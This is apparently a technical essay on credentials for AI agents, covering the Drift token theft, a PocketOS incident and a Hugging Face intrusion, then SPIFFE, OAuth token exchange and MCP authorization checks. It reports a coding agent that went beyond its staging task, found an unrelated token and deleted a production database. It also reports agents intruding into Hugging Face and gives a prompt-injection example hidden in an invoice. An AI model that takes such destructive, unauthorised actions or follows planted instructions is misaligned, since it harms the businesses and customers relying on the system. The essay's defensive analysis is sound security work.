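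Other connections took longer to close. On 9 August the intruder had used tokens for the separate Drift Email integration to reach a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this only on 28 August and revoked those tokens. Some customers had connected Drift to other applications with API keys, which Salesloft could not cancel, so each customer had to revoke its own keys in each application. For the OAuth connections, Salesloft invalidated all the affected tokens at once by replacing the keys Drift uses to authenticate as a client. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September.

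### What a separate identity did for Drift's customers

Drift had its own identity throughout. Salesforce's logs recorded activity under the Drift application and the user account that a customer had set up for it, and Larsen and colleagues told customers to search there. Before the theft, customers could also have cut off Drift without affecting their other software. The tokens therefore met the conditions for an unshared credential until the intruder copied them and became a second holder. From then on, Salesforce recorded the intruder's queries as Drift's.

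Investigators distinguished the intruder's connections from Drift's genuine ones mainly by network address. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of addresses, so they should suspect any successful connection from elsewhere. Salesloft also listed the names that the intruder's tools had sent with their requests, although a more careful intruder could have changed those.

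Drift's separate identity did make the clean-up easier. Salesforce could cancel Drift's tokens as a group, and customers knew which log entries to examine. If Drift had used the same account as a company's other integrations, someone would have had to separate Drift's queries from the others.

Even so, Salesforce also cut its connections to Salesloft's main product, although Salesloft reported no evidence of malicious activity there. Cloudflare disconnected every third-party integration from its Salesforce account, then reconnected them with new secrets. A company that does not yet know how far an intruder has got may reasonably block every caller, even if it could block just one.

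### Okta, Zscaler and the measures that mattered more

CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* compares how the two security companies fared against the same intruder. Okta had told Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from a particular range of network addresses, so Salesforce refused the token when the intruder tried it from outside that range. Zscaler had no such limit and lost customers' contact details, information about their product licences and the text of some support cases.

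This comparison is the best evidence on what would have prevented the theft, because the credential and the intruder were of the same kind in both cases. Drift had its own token at each company, so the address limit made the difference, rather than identity. The limit might not have stopped a more persistent intruder, since this one had already entered Drift's cloud environment and could perhaps have sent requests from there, with the right address. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told CyberScoop that the attackers "were not persistent" and seemed to have run one large script against all the targets.

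Address limits also take work to set up. Bradbury described days and weeks of testing and investigation, and Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) criticizes many software providers for not offering them at all. Drift had at least published its addresses before the attack.

Zscaler's case also shows the risk of leaving an unused credential active. The company stopped using Drift in July, for reasons unrelated to security, but did not plan to retire the token until the end of August. Nobody there needed the token during the ten days in which the intruder was using Drift tokens. If Zscaler had revoked it in July, the intruder would have got nothing from the company. Zscaler revoked it after an alert from Salesforce, about a week after the theft ended. By Google's account, the token should have been invalid for several days by then.

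Bradbury argues that proof of possession, which ties a token to a private key, could have avoided the central problem. Okta sells products that support it, so he has an interest in saying so, but his argument is sound for the tokens themselves. However, Salesloft reports that the intruder took secrets stored in environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts, and a private key stored there would have been taken too. Proof of possession would probably have worked only if Drift had kept its keys in hardware or in a separate service that signs requests without releasing the key. The intruder would then have had to work from inside Drift's own systems, where Salesloft had a better chance of noticing.

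Narrower permissions would have reduced what each token could access. At Cloudflare, the credential for a website chat tool gave access to the text of support cases, including cases in which staff wrote to each other. How much of that access Drift needed depends on how Cloudflare used it, but it is hard to see why a chat tool would need to export the whole archive. By contrast, the Drift Email tokens gave access only to Google Workspace accounts that somebody had specifically connected to Drift, so the intruder could not read the rest of a company's mail.

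Short access token lifetimes would have protected customers only if the intruder could not renew the access, or if the refresh tokens had expired too. The export from Cloudflare took minutes, so a token that lasted an hour would have been enough for it. The intruder returned over several days, but a refresh token can be used to replace an expired access token. A refresh normally also requires the client's own secret, and Salesloft's notices do not make clear whether the intruder had it.

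Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) describes another attack by the same method. From late October, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another supplier whose software connects to Salesforce, and used them against Gainsight's customers. Okta was again a customer and again lost nothing, which it attributes to the same controls.

### PocketOS's production database, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, which those firms depended on. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion about a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway, the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane and Abdelwahab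 disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with narrower permissions, but both say that the agent used a token it found on the user's machine.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. According to Crane, it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume on Railway. To do this, it searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses through which people reach a service. But the token also permitted everything else in the account, and a single request deleted the volume that held the production data in nine seconds.

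Crane asked the agent for an explanation, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model can write a plausible reason for almost anything it has done, so the reply is weak evidence of what went wrong.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes and already knew which agent was responsible for the misuse. Railway's system could not have identified the agent, because it used its owner's credential and its request looked like any command from a person or an automated script with that token.

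One request had done all the damage, so there was no continuing access to cut off, and neither account mentions when anyone revoked the token. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data. It also changed its programming interface so that a deleted volume can be restored for 48 hours, a safeguard its website already had.

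Giving the agent its own identity would not have prevented this. Even if Railway had issued the agent a credential that worked only in staging, Crane's token would still have been in the file, and the agent could still have used it. Railway also could not have enforced a rule against borrowed credentials, because nothing in the request showed that the caller was an agent. A unique identity would have helped only if the agent had also had no access to anyone else's credentials, for instance because it ran on a separate machine without them.

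Proof of possession does little better, because it protects a token that has left its own machine, and this agent was already working on the user's machine. If the private key had been in another file, the agent could have read that too. Even if the key is locked in a chip, a program running under the user's account can often get the chip to sign a request, unless a person has to press a button for each signature.

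Narrower permissions would very probably have prevented the deletion, but Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered them. Crane claims that every Railway token has complete access and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, though he admits that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious.

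Abdelwahab is right that narrower tokens existed, but they might not have saved the database. As he describes them, their scopes determine where a token works, but not which operations it permits. A token for managing the live service's domains would need access to the production environment, which also contained the production database. Crane needed a token that could only change domains. Railway offered finer permissions through OAuth, but those were for outside applications that act on behalf of a user.

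A short lifetime is the other credential measure that could have prevented the harm. Crane had made the token for an occasional administrative job, and Abdelwahab calls it long-lived. If it had expired an hour after Crane last needed it, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it. An agent that found it during that hour could still have used it.

Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens, keeps none on disk and lets the customer choose which projects an agent can reach. An agent connected to it could still go rogue, although he says the server's fixed set of tools makes that impossible. The agent at PocketOS bypassed the safeguards on Railway's website by sending a request directly with a token it had found, and an agent connected to the MCP server could do the same if it found such a token. The 48-hour delay protects against this more reliably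 because it applies whatever credential the caller presents.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported on 16 July that an AI agent system had gained access to internal data and to several credentials meant for the company's own services (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Stolen credentials helped the agents reach production systems, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). The operator was unknown until 20 July, about a week after the intrusion, when OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Hugging Face ended the access by replacing the compromised credentials and rebuilding the affected systems, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

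### Four measures compared

The judgements below are estimates of what would probably have happened if the organisation had used one measure properly and changed nothing else. "Prevent" means that the main harm would probably not have occurred, "limit" means that it would have been smaller, and "only help trace" means that it would have been easier to establish what had happened. Unique identity alone would not have prevented or limited the harm in any of the three incidents. The entries for Hugging Face are the least certain because they are based on a general description of the credentials.

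| Incident | Unique identity | Proof of possession | Narrow permissions | Short lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Only help trace; Drift already had its own identity | Prevent, if the intruder could not copy or use the private key | Limit | Limit, if the intruder could not renew the tokens |
| PocketOS | Only help trace; the owner already knew which agent it was | Only help trace; the agent was on the machine that would have held the key | Prevent, if the token could change only domains | Prevent, if the token had expired before the agent found it |
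| Hugging Face | Only help trace; it could show whose credential the agents used, but not who ran them | Limit, if the keys were out of reach | Limit | Limit |

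## How a system checks an agent before letting it in

Short lifetimes and proof of possession depend on how a company issues credentials, while narrow permissions depend on what the receiving system checks. A single request involves both. Suppose a company runs an agent called invoice-checker on its own servers. A finance clerk asks why invoice 4417 is still unpaid, and the agent has to read that invoice in the company's database. A web service in front of the database accepts or refuses each request. Below, "the database" means the database and this service together.

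### Issuing the credential

When invoice-checker starts, it has no key or password. Somebody would have to store one in a file or setting, where other programs could find it, as the agent at PocketOS found its owner's token. The platform that runs invoice-checker therefore has to identify it in some other way.

SPIRE, an open-source implementation of the SPIFFE standard, uses a central server and a small helper program on every machine. (SPIRE's own name for the helper is "agent", although it involves no language model.) Issuance goes as follows:

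1. The helper shows the server which machine it is on, for example by sending a document that the cloud provider signed for that machine.
2. Invoice-checker opens a local connection to the helper and asks for an identity. It sends no name and no secret.
3. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end. It collects facts about that process, such as its user account and the software image it started from, and compares them with entries that an administrator registered earlier. One entry might give the name finance/invoice-checker to any process that started from a certain image on the finance machines.
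4. If an entry matches, the helper generates a new pair of keys, and the server signs a certificate that ties the public key to the name. By default the certificate lasts an hour, and the helper replaces the certificate and the keys before then.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of issuance for agents. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It lets each company choose which facts to check, but suggests that riskier deployments may need several independent ones, such as evidence from a security chip as well as the software image.

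The checks establish which program is running and where, but not what it will do. An agent may read its instructions from a database after it starts, and its model may run on another company's servers. Editing those instructions does not change the software image, so SPIRE issues the same certificate as before.

Yaron Sheffer, in a June 2026 review of the draft quoted in a mailing-list reply by Bu (2026), wanted the draft to treat the certificate alone as sufficient for calls that stay inside one trust domain and involve no delegation. OAuth would be added only when an agent acts on someone else's authority. Invoice-checker is working for the clerk, so it also needs an access token.

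### Keeping the credential away from the model

Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model access to the agent's credentials, or to any credential for a tool or service. A model can repeat anything it has read. If a credential were in the prompt, an attacker could hide an instruction in an invoice to email the credential, and the model might comply. The prompt also goes to whoever hosts the model, and it often ends up in logs.

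The model does not need the credential. It returns text that names a tool, read_invoice, and the invoice number, 4417. The agent's program turns that text into a request, adds the token, signs with the private key and sends the request. When the reply comes, the program passes the invoice to the model without the token.

Bu would separate the two further by keeping the keys in a component that receives only constrained requests from the model's side and can reject them. If that component supported only one operation, such as reading an invoice by number, no text from the model could cause a payment.

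A misled model can still make harmful requests that the component allows, which is the confused deputy problem again. A subtler gap exists if the agent can run commands on its machine. SPIRE's helper identifies a process by facts such as its user account, so a command that the agent starts under the same account may match the same entry and receive a certificate in the agent's name. The company can close this gap by running such commands under another account or in a separate container that no entry covers.

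### The token

The clerk approves reading invoices at the company's authorization server, and the agent exchanges the resulting code for an access token. During the exchange the agent authenticates with its new certificate, since Kasselman and colleagues rule out static client secrets here. The decoded token might look like this, with the names of the issuer and the audience shortened from full web addresses:

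```json
{
  "iss": "auth.company.example",
  "client_id": "spiffe://company.example/finance/invoice-checker",
  "sub": "clerk-2093",
  "aud": "invoices.company.example",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791367500,
  "jti": "b81f-4417-02",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint of the agent's public key" }
}
```

The token identifies both the agent, in client_id, and the clerk, in sub (subject). The audience (aud) is the invoice database. The server issued the token at 10:00 UTC on 7 October 2026 (iat), and it expires at 10:05 (exp). Both times are recorded as seconds since the start of 1970. The jti is the token's serial number, and cnf ties the token to the agent's key.

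### Eight checks

The agent signs a proof with the private key and sends it with the token and its request. The database then runs the eight checks below, stopping at the first failure and logging the refusal. No single standard lists all eight checks, which combine OAuth's rules for tokens with the register and audit log that guidance on agents adds.

1. Look for a credential. If there is none, reply 401 and name the type that the database accepts.
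2. Find the issuer in the database's own list and verify the token's signature with that issuer's key. If the issuer is not listed or the signature is wrong, reply 401.
3. Compare the expiry time with the clock. If it has passed, reply 401.
4. Compare the audience with the database's own name. If they differ, reply 401.
5. Verify the proof of possession. The key behind it must match the fingerprint in the token, and the proof must be recent, meant for this request and new to the database. Otherwise reply 401.
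6. Look up the client_id in the register of agents. If it is missing, suspended or retired, or if it belongs to a generic account, reply 401.
7. Ask whether policy allows this agent to perform this action for this user. If not, reply 403.
8. Write the decision to the log, then carry out the action. If the log is unavailable, reply 503, which means that the service is temporarily unavailable, and do nothing.

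The database must check the token's signature before relying on its contents, because until then anybody could have written them. It must also take the verification key from its own list. If it fetched the key from an address in the token, an attacker could include the address of his own key, and the signature would verify.

A signature remains valid even after somebody withdraws the permission. Checking the register shows whether the company has suspended the agent. But if the clerk withdraws her approval, the database can detect this only by checking the token with the authorization server or receiving a notice from it; otherwise, the token works until 10:05.

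Keeping a register at every database is laborious, and Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, explains why companies often don't. The person who creates an agent usually has no authority to set up credentials at the systems it will use, so in practice every agent in an installation shares a single credential. Carleton, who works at Anthropic but is not presenting the company's position, proposes that an authorization server approve the platform's issuer once and then accept agents it has never seen. The platform would keep the register and retire an agent by no longer signing for it.

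Under that proposal, a retired agent keeps its access until its last signed statement and its last access token have both expired. The sample statement in Carleton's draft lasts five minutes. If the agent used that statement just before it expired to get a one-hour token, it could keep working for 65 minutes after its retirement. To cut off an agent faster, a system still needs its own list of suspended names.

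The policy check has to consider the permissions of both the clerk and the agent, invoice-checker. The clerk may be allowed to approve payments that the agent is not, so if the database checked only her permissions, the agent could approve them too. The agent may also be able to read invoices from departments that the clerk has no right to see, and she could use it to read them if the database checked only the agent's permissions. It is safe to allow only actions that both have permission to take and that fall within the token's scope.

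Kasselman and colleagues require the log to record at least the agent's identifier, the user if there is one, the resource, the action, the decision, the time and a reference for the request. They also want it to include the record of any risk assessment that influenced the decision. The log should contain the token's serial number or a hash of the token, not the token itself. Anyone who read a bearer token in the log could use it until it expired, though they couldn't use the sample token without the agent's key.

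### Four requests that fail

Each of these requests arrives at 10:02 with a correctly signed, unexpired token.

| Request | First failed check | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice-checker sends a token that it obtained for the calendar service | 4, audience | 401 |
| A thief sends the sample token, copied from a log, with a proof signed by his own key | 5, proof of possession | 401 |
| An old script sends a token for the account "finance-automation", with a valid proof | 6, register | 401 |
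| Invoice-checker follows hidden text in an invoice and asks to change a supplier's bank details | 7, policy | 403 |

The thief gets past four checks because everything in the token is genuine. If the database accepted bearer tokens, it would skip the fifth check and send him the invoice. The request to change bank details comes from the right agent with the right key, and the database refuses it only because the agent has no permission to write. If the agent had that permission for another part of its job, the database would have changed the details.

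A 401 means the caller needs a different or fresher credential, while a 403 means the database accepts the caller's identity but refuses the action. The generic account is a borderline case, because the script did prove which account it was using. A 401 seems better, since the script needs a new identity rather than more permissions.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the protocol's revision of 28 July 2026, adds information to both replies. The 401 includes an address where the agent can find out which authorization server to use, and should also list the permissions (scope) needed. The 403 should name the missing permission. An agent acting for a user should then ask the authorization server for a new token that covers both that permission and the ones the agent already had.

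For an honest agent this saves time. But the agent that read the hidden text can use the 403 to learn how to get the permission it lacks. The authorization server has to stop it by declining the request or by asking the clerk, perhaps through a notification on her phone. Kasselman and colleagues do not accept a click in the agent's own window as approval, because the confirmation must reach the authorization server. Detailed refusals can also help an attacker. According to the IETF's minutes, a participant at a July 2026 meeting asked whether someone could use the specific errors in another proposal to learn about a system. It is safer to send the caller only what it needs to try again and keep the full reason in the log.

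### Proofs of possession and proxies

The fifth check depends on how the agent proves that it holds the key. The four main methods differ most when a proxy stands between the agent and the database. A proxy is a server that forwards requests, for example to spread the load over several machines. Many proxies end the caller's encrypted connection and open a new one to the system behind them.

With mutual TLS, an agent proves it holds the private key for its certificate by signing part of the exchange that opens the connection. That proof covers every later request on the connection. Kasselman and colleagues consider mutual TLS well suited to short-lived certificates, but if a proxy ends the connection, the proof doesn't reach the database behind it. The proxy then has to act as a gateway, checking the certificate and passing the agent's name on in a header, and the database must refuse requests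 that arrive by any other route.

With DPoP, the agent sends a signed statement with each request. The statement contains the request's method and web address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the access token. A proxy can forward the statement unchanged, but if it rewrites the request's web address, the database needs the original address to compare with the signed one.

WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is an IETF working group that writes standards for identifying software. Its identity token ties a program's name to a public key. The program signs a separate proof token with the matching private key. The proof token contains an audience, an expiry time, a unique identifier and a hash of the identity token. It can also contain hashes of other tokens, such as a token describing the transaction.

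HTTP message signatures cover parts of the request itself. The WIMSE version requires signatures over the method, the path, a digest of the body and the identity token. According to the IETF's July minutes, the signature also has a new audience field, which identifies the intended recipient even after a proxy has rewritten the address.

| Method | What the agent signs | Behind a proxy that ends the encrypted connection |
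|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | The opening of the connection | Does not survive; the proxy must vouch for the agent |
| DPoP | Method, address, time, unique number, hash of the access token | Survives, if the database knows the original address |
| WIMSE proof token | Audience, expiry, unique identifier, hash of the identity token | Survives |
| HTTP message signatures, WIMSE version | Method, path, digest of the body, identity token | Survives, unless the proxy changes a signed part |

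Of these, only the message signature lets the database check that nobody changed the body in transit. This makes little difference when an agent reads invoice 4417. But if the agent pays it, a compromised proxy could change the amount from £180 to £18,000, and a DPoP statement would still verify because it doesn't cover the amount.

The three methods that work through a proxy don't tie their proofs to a connection, so a thief who intercepts a whole request can send it again. The database prevents this by accepting only recent proofs and storing their unique numbers so it can reject repeats. If it accepts proofs for 60 seconds and receives 100 requests a second, it has to store about 6,000 numbers. When several machines handle requests for the database, they must share the stored numbers, or the thief can send the copy to a different machine.

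Some SPIFFE credentials do not prove possession of a cryptographic key. Kasselman and colleagues classify SPIFFE's short-lived token format, the JWT-SVID, as a bearer credential. A company could therefore check an agent carefully at start-up and then give it a token that would work equally well for anyone who stole it.

DPoP and the general method of signing HTTP messages are published standards, but the WIMSE methods were still drafts in September 2026. At that time, the WIMSE group was holding its last call for comments on the HTTP signature draft and still discussing the proof token (IETF mailing-list index, 2026). The HTTP signature draft is not aligned with separate work on signed requests to public websites.

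### The IETF draft on agents

Kasselman and colleagues call the whole arrangement, from the agent's name to its audit log, an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). At the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026) meeting, they argued that an agent is software and that existing standards for identifying software are mostly enough. They propose no new protocol.

The draft requires every agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE ID and must stay the same for as long as the identity exists. Invoice-checker therefore can't have one name at the database and another at the calendar service, so an investigator can match the two logs. The requirement doesn't specify whether each running copy counts as a separate agent, so 200 copies sharing one SPIFFE ID would seem to comply.

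The draft calls static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity" because they have no cryptographic tie to their holder, convey no identity, usually last a long time and are hard to replace. The claim that they convey no identity is too strong for a key that only one program has ever used, since the service can at least recognise that program, but the other objections still apply fully. Where an old system accepts only static keys, the draft allows the agent to exchange its main credential for one that the system accepts.

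The draft's 6 July 2026 version is informational, and the IETF warns readers to cite such drafts only as work in progress. According to the IETF's page on the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, the WIMSE group had adopted it by 9 September, and a group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced it. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change a good deal. Several of the six authors work for companies that sell identity or security products, including Okta, Ping Identity and Zscaler, which is a reason to look at the objections.

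The IETF's July minutes record more support than opposition. One participant objected that the draft conflates definitions, and another did not believe that all agents are workloads. In the review that Bu quotes, Sheffer found the approach poorly suited to agents that a company rents from a supplier, because the company may be unable to inspect them or control their identity. This objection is serious because SPIRE's checks work only on machines where the company can install the helper. Sheffer also noted that the draft explained how to issue and renew credentials but not how to withdraw them when an agent is retired, and the July version still does not.

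### The July 2026 rules of the Model Context Protocol

The company might put its database behind a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that offers read_invoice as a tool, and that server would then run the checks. MCP's July rules require the server to validate that each token was meant for it, reject any that wasn't, and not pass any tokens on.

The audience rule protects the database from other services that the agent uses. Suppose invoice-checker also sends a token to a currency converter run by another firm. If the database ignored the audience, the converter's operator could use that token to read the company's invoices. Agents must therefore name the intended server whenever they ask for a token. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, notes that this has been required since June 2025, but that many implementations still omit the server's check of the audience.

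Token passthrough, where the MCP server forwards the agent's token to the database, works only if the database breaks the audience rule and accepts a token meant for a different system. Any service that receives such tokens can then use them at the database. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires the MCP server to obtain a separate token for any system it calls. The new token should still name the agent and the clerk; otherwise the database's log will show only the MCP server. Keeping those names is harder when the next system belongs to another organisation.

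The July revision also tightened credential storage by requiring agents to file each client credential under the authorization server that issued it and never use it at another (Model Context Protocol, 2026, list of changes). Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six such refinements and finds none fundamentally new, since OAuth deployments have dealt with the same problems for years.

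MCP servers do not have to support authorization, as was already true in the March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025). For servers that do support it and work over the web, the rules recommend the procedure above but do not require it. Buyers of a product that supports MCP therefore still have to ask whether it checks its callers. The rules also call for the bearer form of the authorization header, and they recommend short-lived tokens but do not require them. A thief with a live token for the right server would pass the audience check.

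The procedure does not cover local servers. An agent can start an MCP server as a program on the same machine and talk to it directly, and Model Context Protocol advises such servers to take their credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. In practice, the credential is often a static API key. The local server has little need to authenticate the agent that started it, but the remote service it calls is a system boundary, and that service may have only the key to identify the agent. An agent can therefore follow the July rules completely and still present a key that ten other agents use.

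### Copied keys

A database can refuse every request that lacks a credential, because it only has to check whether one is present. It can't detect a copied private key as reliably. The database verifies a signature using the message, the signature and the public key. This shows that the signer had the private key, but not which machine did the signing, so a copied key works as well as the original.

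Short-lived keys limit how long a stolen copy works. If a thief copies invoice-checker's key at 10:00 and the certificate expires at 10:40, the copy stops working after 40 minutes. But a thief who still has access to the machine can copy the next key too.

A key is harder to copy if it is held in hardware. A security chip generates the key, computes signatures on request and has no command for releasing the key. A thief can then use the key only through the agent's machine, and only while he has access to it. Kasselman and colleagues recommend hardware where it is available but do not make it compulsory. A signature does not show whether a chip made it, so the issuer has to check that a chip holds the key when it issues the credential, usually through a certificate from the chip's maker, and record the result in the credential.

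A thief with access to the machine can also collect signatures for later. In ten minutes, he could have the chip sign a thousand DPoP statements dated for the following afternoon. The database can prevent this by issuing a random number that every statement must include, since nobody can sign a number before the database has chosen it. The thief would also need a valid token that afternoon, which is another reason to keep tokens short-lived.

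A system can detect a stolen credential if both the agent and the thief use it. The clearest sign comes from single-use refresh tokens, which the Model Context Protocol requires for clients that cannot keep a secret. Each time the agent uses its refresh token, it gets a new one. If a thief copies the token and both use it, the second attempt reveals to the authorization server that two parties hold it. The server can't tell which is the thief, so it should cancel access for both. If the agent has finished its work and never returns, the thief can keep renewing access without causing a conflict.

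Weaker signs include one key sending requests from two distant networks in the same minute, or sending more requests than one process could produce. These signs are useful only if each running copy of the agent has its own key, because 200 copies sharing a key would normally appear in many places at once. A thief can avoid these signs by working from the agent's network or waiting until the agent is idle. The intruder in the Drift case stood out because genuine traffic came from a short list of addresses.

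False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a company has 1,000 agent keys, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of looking suspicious for an innocent reason, such as a move to another data centre. That produces about 365 false alarms a year. If thieves copy two keys and the monitor catches both, only about one alarm in 180 is real. These figures are invented, but thefts are probably much rarer than innocent moves in most companies.

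With automatic issuance, the company can act on an alarm without investigating it first. The database can refuse the suspicious credential, and invoice-checker can go back to the helper on its machine, pass the start-up checks again and receive a new key. This delays a legitimate agent only briefly, while a thief on another machine cannot pass the checks. The database can also warn other systems. Kasselman and colleagues recommend using the Shared Signals Framework, an existing standard, for these warnings, and require anyone who receives one to stop relying on earlier decisions that it overturns.

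None of these checks can detect agents that share a key without copying it. Ten agents could send their requests to one signing service that holds a single key in a chip. The key never leaves the hardware, every proof is fresh, and all the requests come from one address. At the IETF's July meeting, after a presentation about sub-agents that act under their parent's identity, a participant asked how anyone could share a credential that requires proof of possession. A shared signing service is one way, and the database's operator could find out about it only if the company disclosed it.

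## How identity and authority carry over to another organisation's system

The database could run its eight checks because the same company chose the issuer, kept the register and ran the machine invoice-checker started on. Suppose invoice-checker sends a similar request to a supplier, asking why a bill is higher than the quote. Its credentials are valid, but the company's issuer is not on the supplier's list, so the second check fails and the agent gets a 401.

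If the supplier added the company's key to its list, it could confirm that the company signed the agent's credential, but not that the company had good reason to. SPIRE's start-up checks supply that reason, but the supplier cannot run them on the company's servers. South concludes that this kind of identity does not extend naturally across organisations, and that an agent needs one that outsiders can verify without seeing where it runs.

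Names can also clash, because two of the supplier's customers may each have an agent called "purchasing-agent". *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual's draft for the IETF, identifies an agent by its issuer and name together. It lets a system treat two names as the same agent only if somebody has configured a rule that links them.

Even an agent whose identity has been verified needs someone's authority to spend money. The company's authorization server records who approved a purchase and up to what amount, but the supplier cannot read that record.

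### Impersonation and delegation in a token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) provides for both impersonation, in which the receiving system sees only the user, and delegation, in which it also sees the agent. An impersonation token can be much safer than a borrowed password because it can be limited to one operation for one minute.

Impersonation and delegation tokens both name the employee as the subject (sub), but a delegation token also names the agent as the actor (act). If the employee later denies ordering £540 worth of lamps, the supplier's log shows that she ordered them if the agent used an impersonation token, or that the purchasing agent ordered them for her if it used a delegation token. The supplier can also use the actor field to block the agent while still accepting her own orders.

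The invoice-checker token identified the agent in client_id instead, as Kasselman and colleagues recommend. McGuinness objects that client_id identifies only a registration at an authorization server. Several agents may share one registration, and an intermediary may send the request. His draft keeps client_id for the registration and uses act for the agent, with an optional label marking it as an AI agent. If each agent has its own registration, as invoice-checker did, the two approaches give the same information. Between companies, a separate field for the agent is safer because the supplier does not know how its customers register their agents.

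Neither version clearly provides for a group of users. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) gives the example of an agent that serves a chat channel of twelve people with different permissions. Somebody has to decide whether the agent may do anything that at least one member may do or only what every member may do, and OAuth cannot express either rule.

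### Three hops from an employee to a delivery firm

An employee tells her company's purchasing agent to buy twelve desk lamps, and lets it spend up to £2,000 on office supplies this week. The agent orders the lamps from a supplier's sales agent for £540. The sales agent then books a delivery firm to take them to her office.

| | Employee to purchasing agent | Purchasing agent to sales agent | Sales agent to delivery firm |
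|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer of the token | Her company's authorization server | The supplier's authorization server | The delivery firm's authorization server |
| Audience | Her company's budget system | The supplier's sales agent | The delivery firm's booking service |
| User (sub) | The employee | The employee | The employee |
| Acting agent (act) | Purchasing agent | Purchasing agent | Sales agent, with the purchasing agent recorded as the earlier actor |
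| Permission | Spend up to £2,000 on office supplies this week | Place one order for twelve lamps, for up to £540 | Book one delivery of that order to one address |

At the first hop, the employee logs in at her company's authorization server and approves the limit. The purchasing agent gets a token for the budget system, which sets aside £540. The supplier would refuse this token even if it recognised the issuer, because the token's audience is the budget system.

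To make the second hop, the purchasing agent takes its token back to the company's authorization server and requests a grant addressed to the supplier's authorization server. The grant is a short signed statement that the employee has authorised this agent to place this order. The supplier's server checks the signature, applies its own rules and issues its own access token. The sales agent therefore needs to trust only the supplier's server, and only the two authorization servers need to be configured to recognise each other.

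The third hop repeats the procedure. The sales agent gets a grant from the supplier's server and exchanges it at the delivery firm's server. Without its times and serial number, and with shortened names, the final token might look like this in the format that McGuinness proposes:

```json
{
  "iss": "auth.delivery.example",
  "aud": "bookings.delivery.example",
  "sub": "buyer.example/employee-318",
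  "act": {
    "iss": "auth.supplier.example",
    "sub": "sales-agent",
    "sub_profile": "ai_agent",
    "act": {
      "iss": "auth.buyer.example",
      "sub": "purchasing-agent",
      "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
    }
  },
  "scope": "delivery:create",
  "order": "A-2207",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint of the sales agent's public key" }
}
```

The outer act identifies the agent calling now, and the inner act identifies the agent before it. A longer chain would have more layers. The order field is made up for this example, and the supplier and the delivery firm would have to agree on its meaning.

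### Four mechanisms and their uses

Token exchange, which Jones and colleagues define, lets a program trade one token for another at an authorization server. The program sends a subject token, which represents the employee, and can add an actor token, which represents the agent. It also names the audience and scope it wants. An agent can therefore get a narrower token, or one for a different system, without asking the employee to log in again.

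Three details of the standard matter for agents. The actor token is optional, and the server decides whether the new token names both parties, so a careless configuration lets an agent impersonate the party it acts for. An agent that requests two permissions and lists three services is asking for both permissions at all three. If the server does not require callers to authenticate, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

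Identity chaining carries authority to another organisation through the two-step procedure from the second and third hops. The agent exchanges its token for a grant in its own organisation, then presents the grant to the other organisation's authorization server.

The identity assertion grant (ID-JAG) is a version of this for companies whose staff use many outside services through one login. Suppose the lamp buyer's company also uses a hosted expenses service and a hosted project planner, and both trust the company's login provider. When the employee logs in, the provider issues a signed statement of who she is. Her agent trades that statement for a grant to the expenses service, so she does not have to log in there. South adds that this lets the company control from one place which applications an agent can reach. ID-JAG would not help with the delivery firm, which has no reason to trust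 the company's login provider.

Transaction tokens protect a request after it has arrived. The supplier's sales agent may pass the order to separate programs for stock, pricing and payment. If the agent forwarded the access token to each program, anyone who found the token in a log or crash dump could place another order for a larger amount. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token for one that contains the details of this transaction, such as the amount. Nobody can use the new token as an access token or for a different transaction, and it normally expires quickly. According to the OpenID Foundation, transaction tokens were not yet widely implemented in March 2026.

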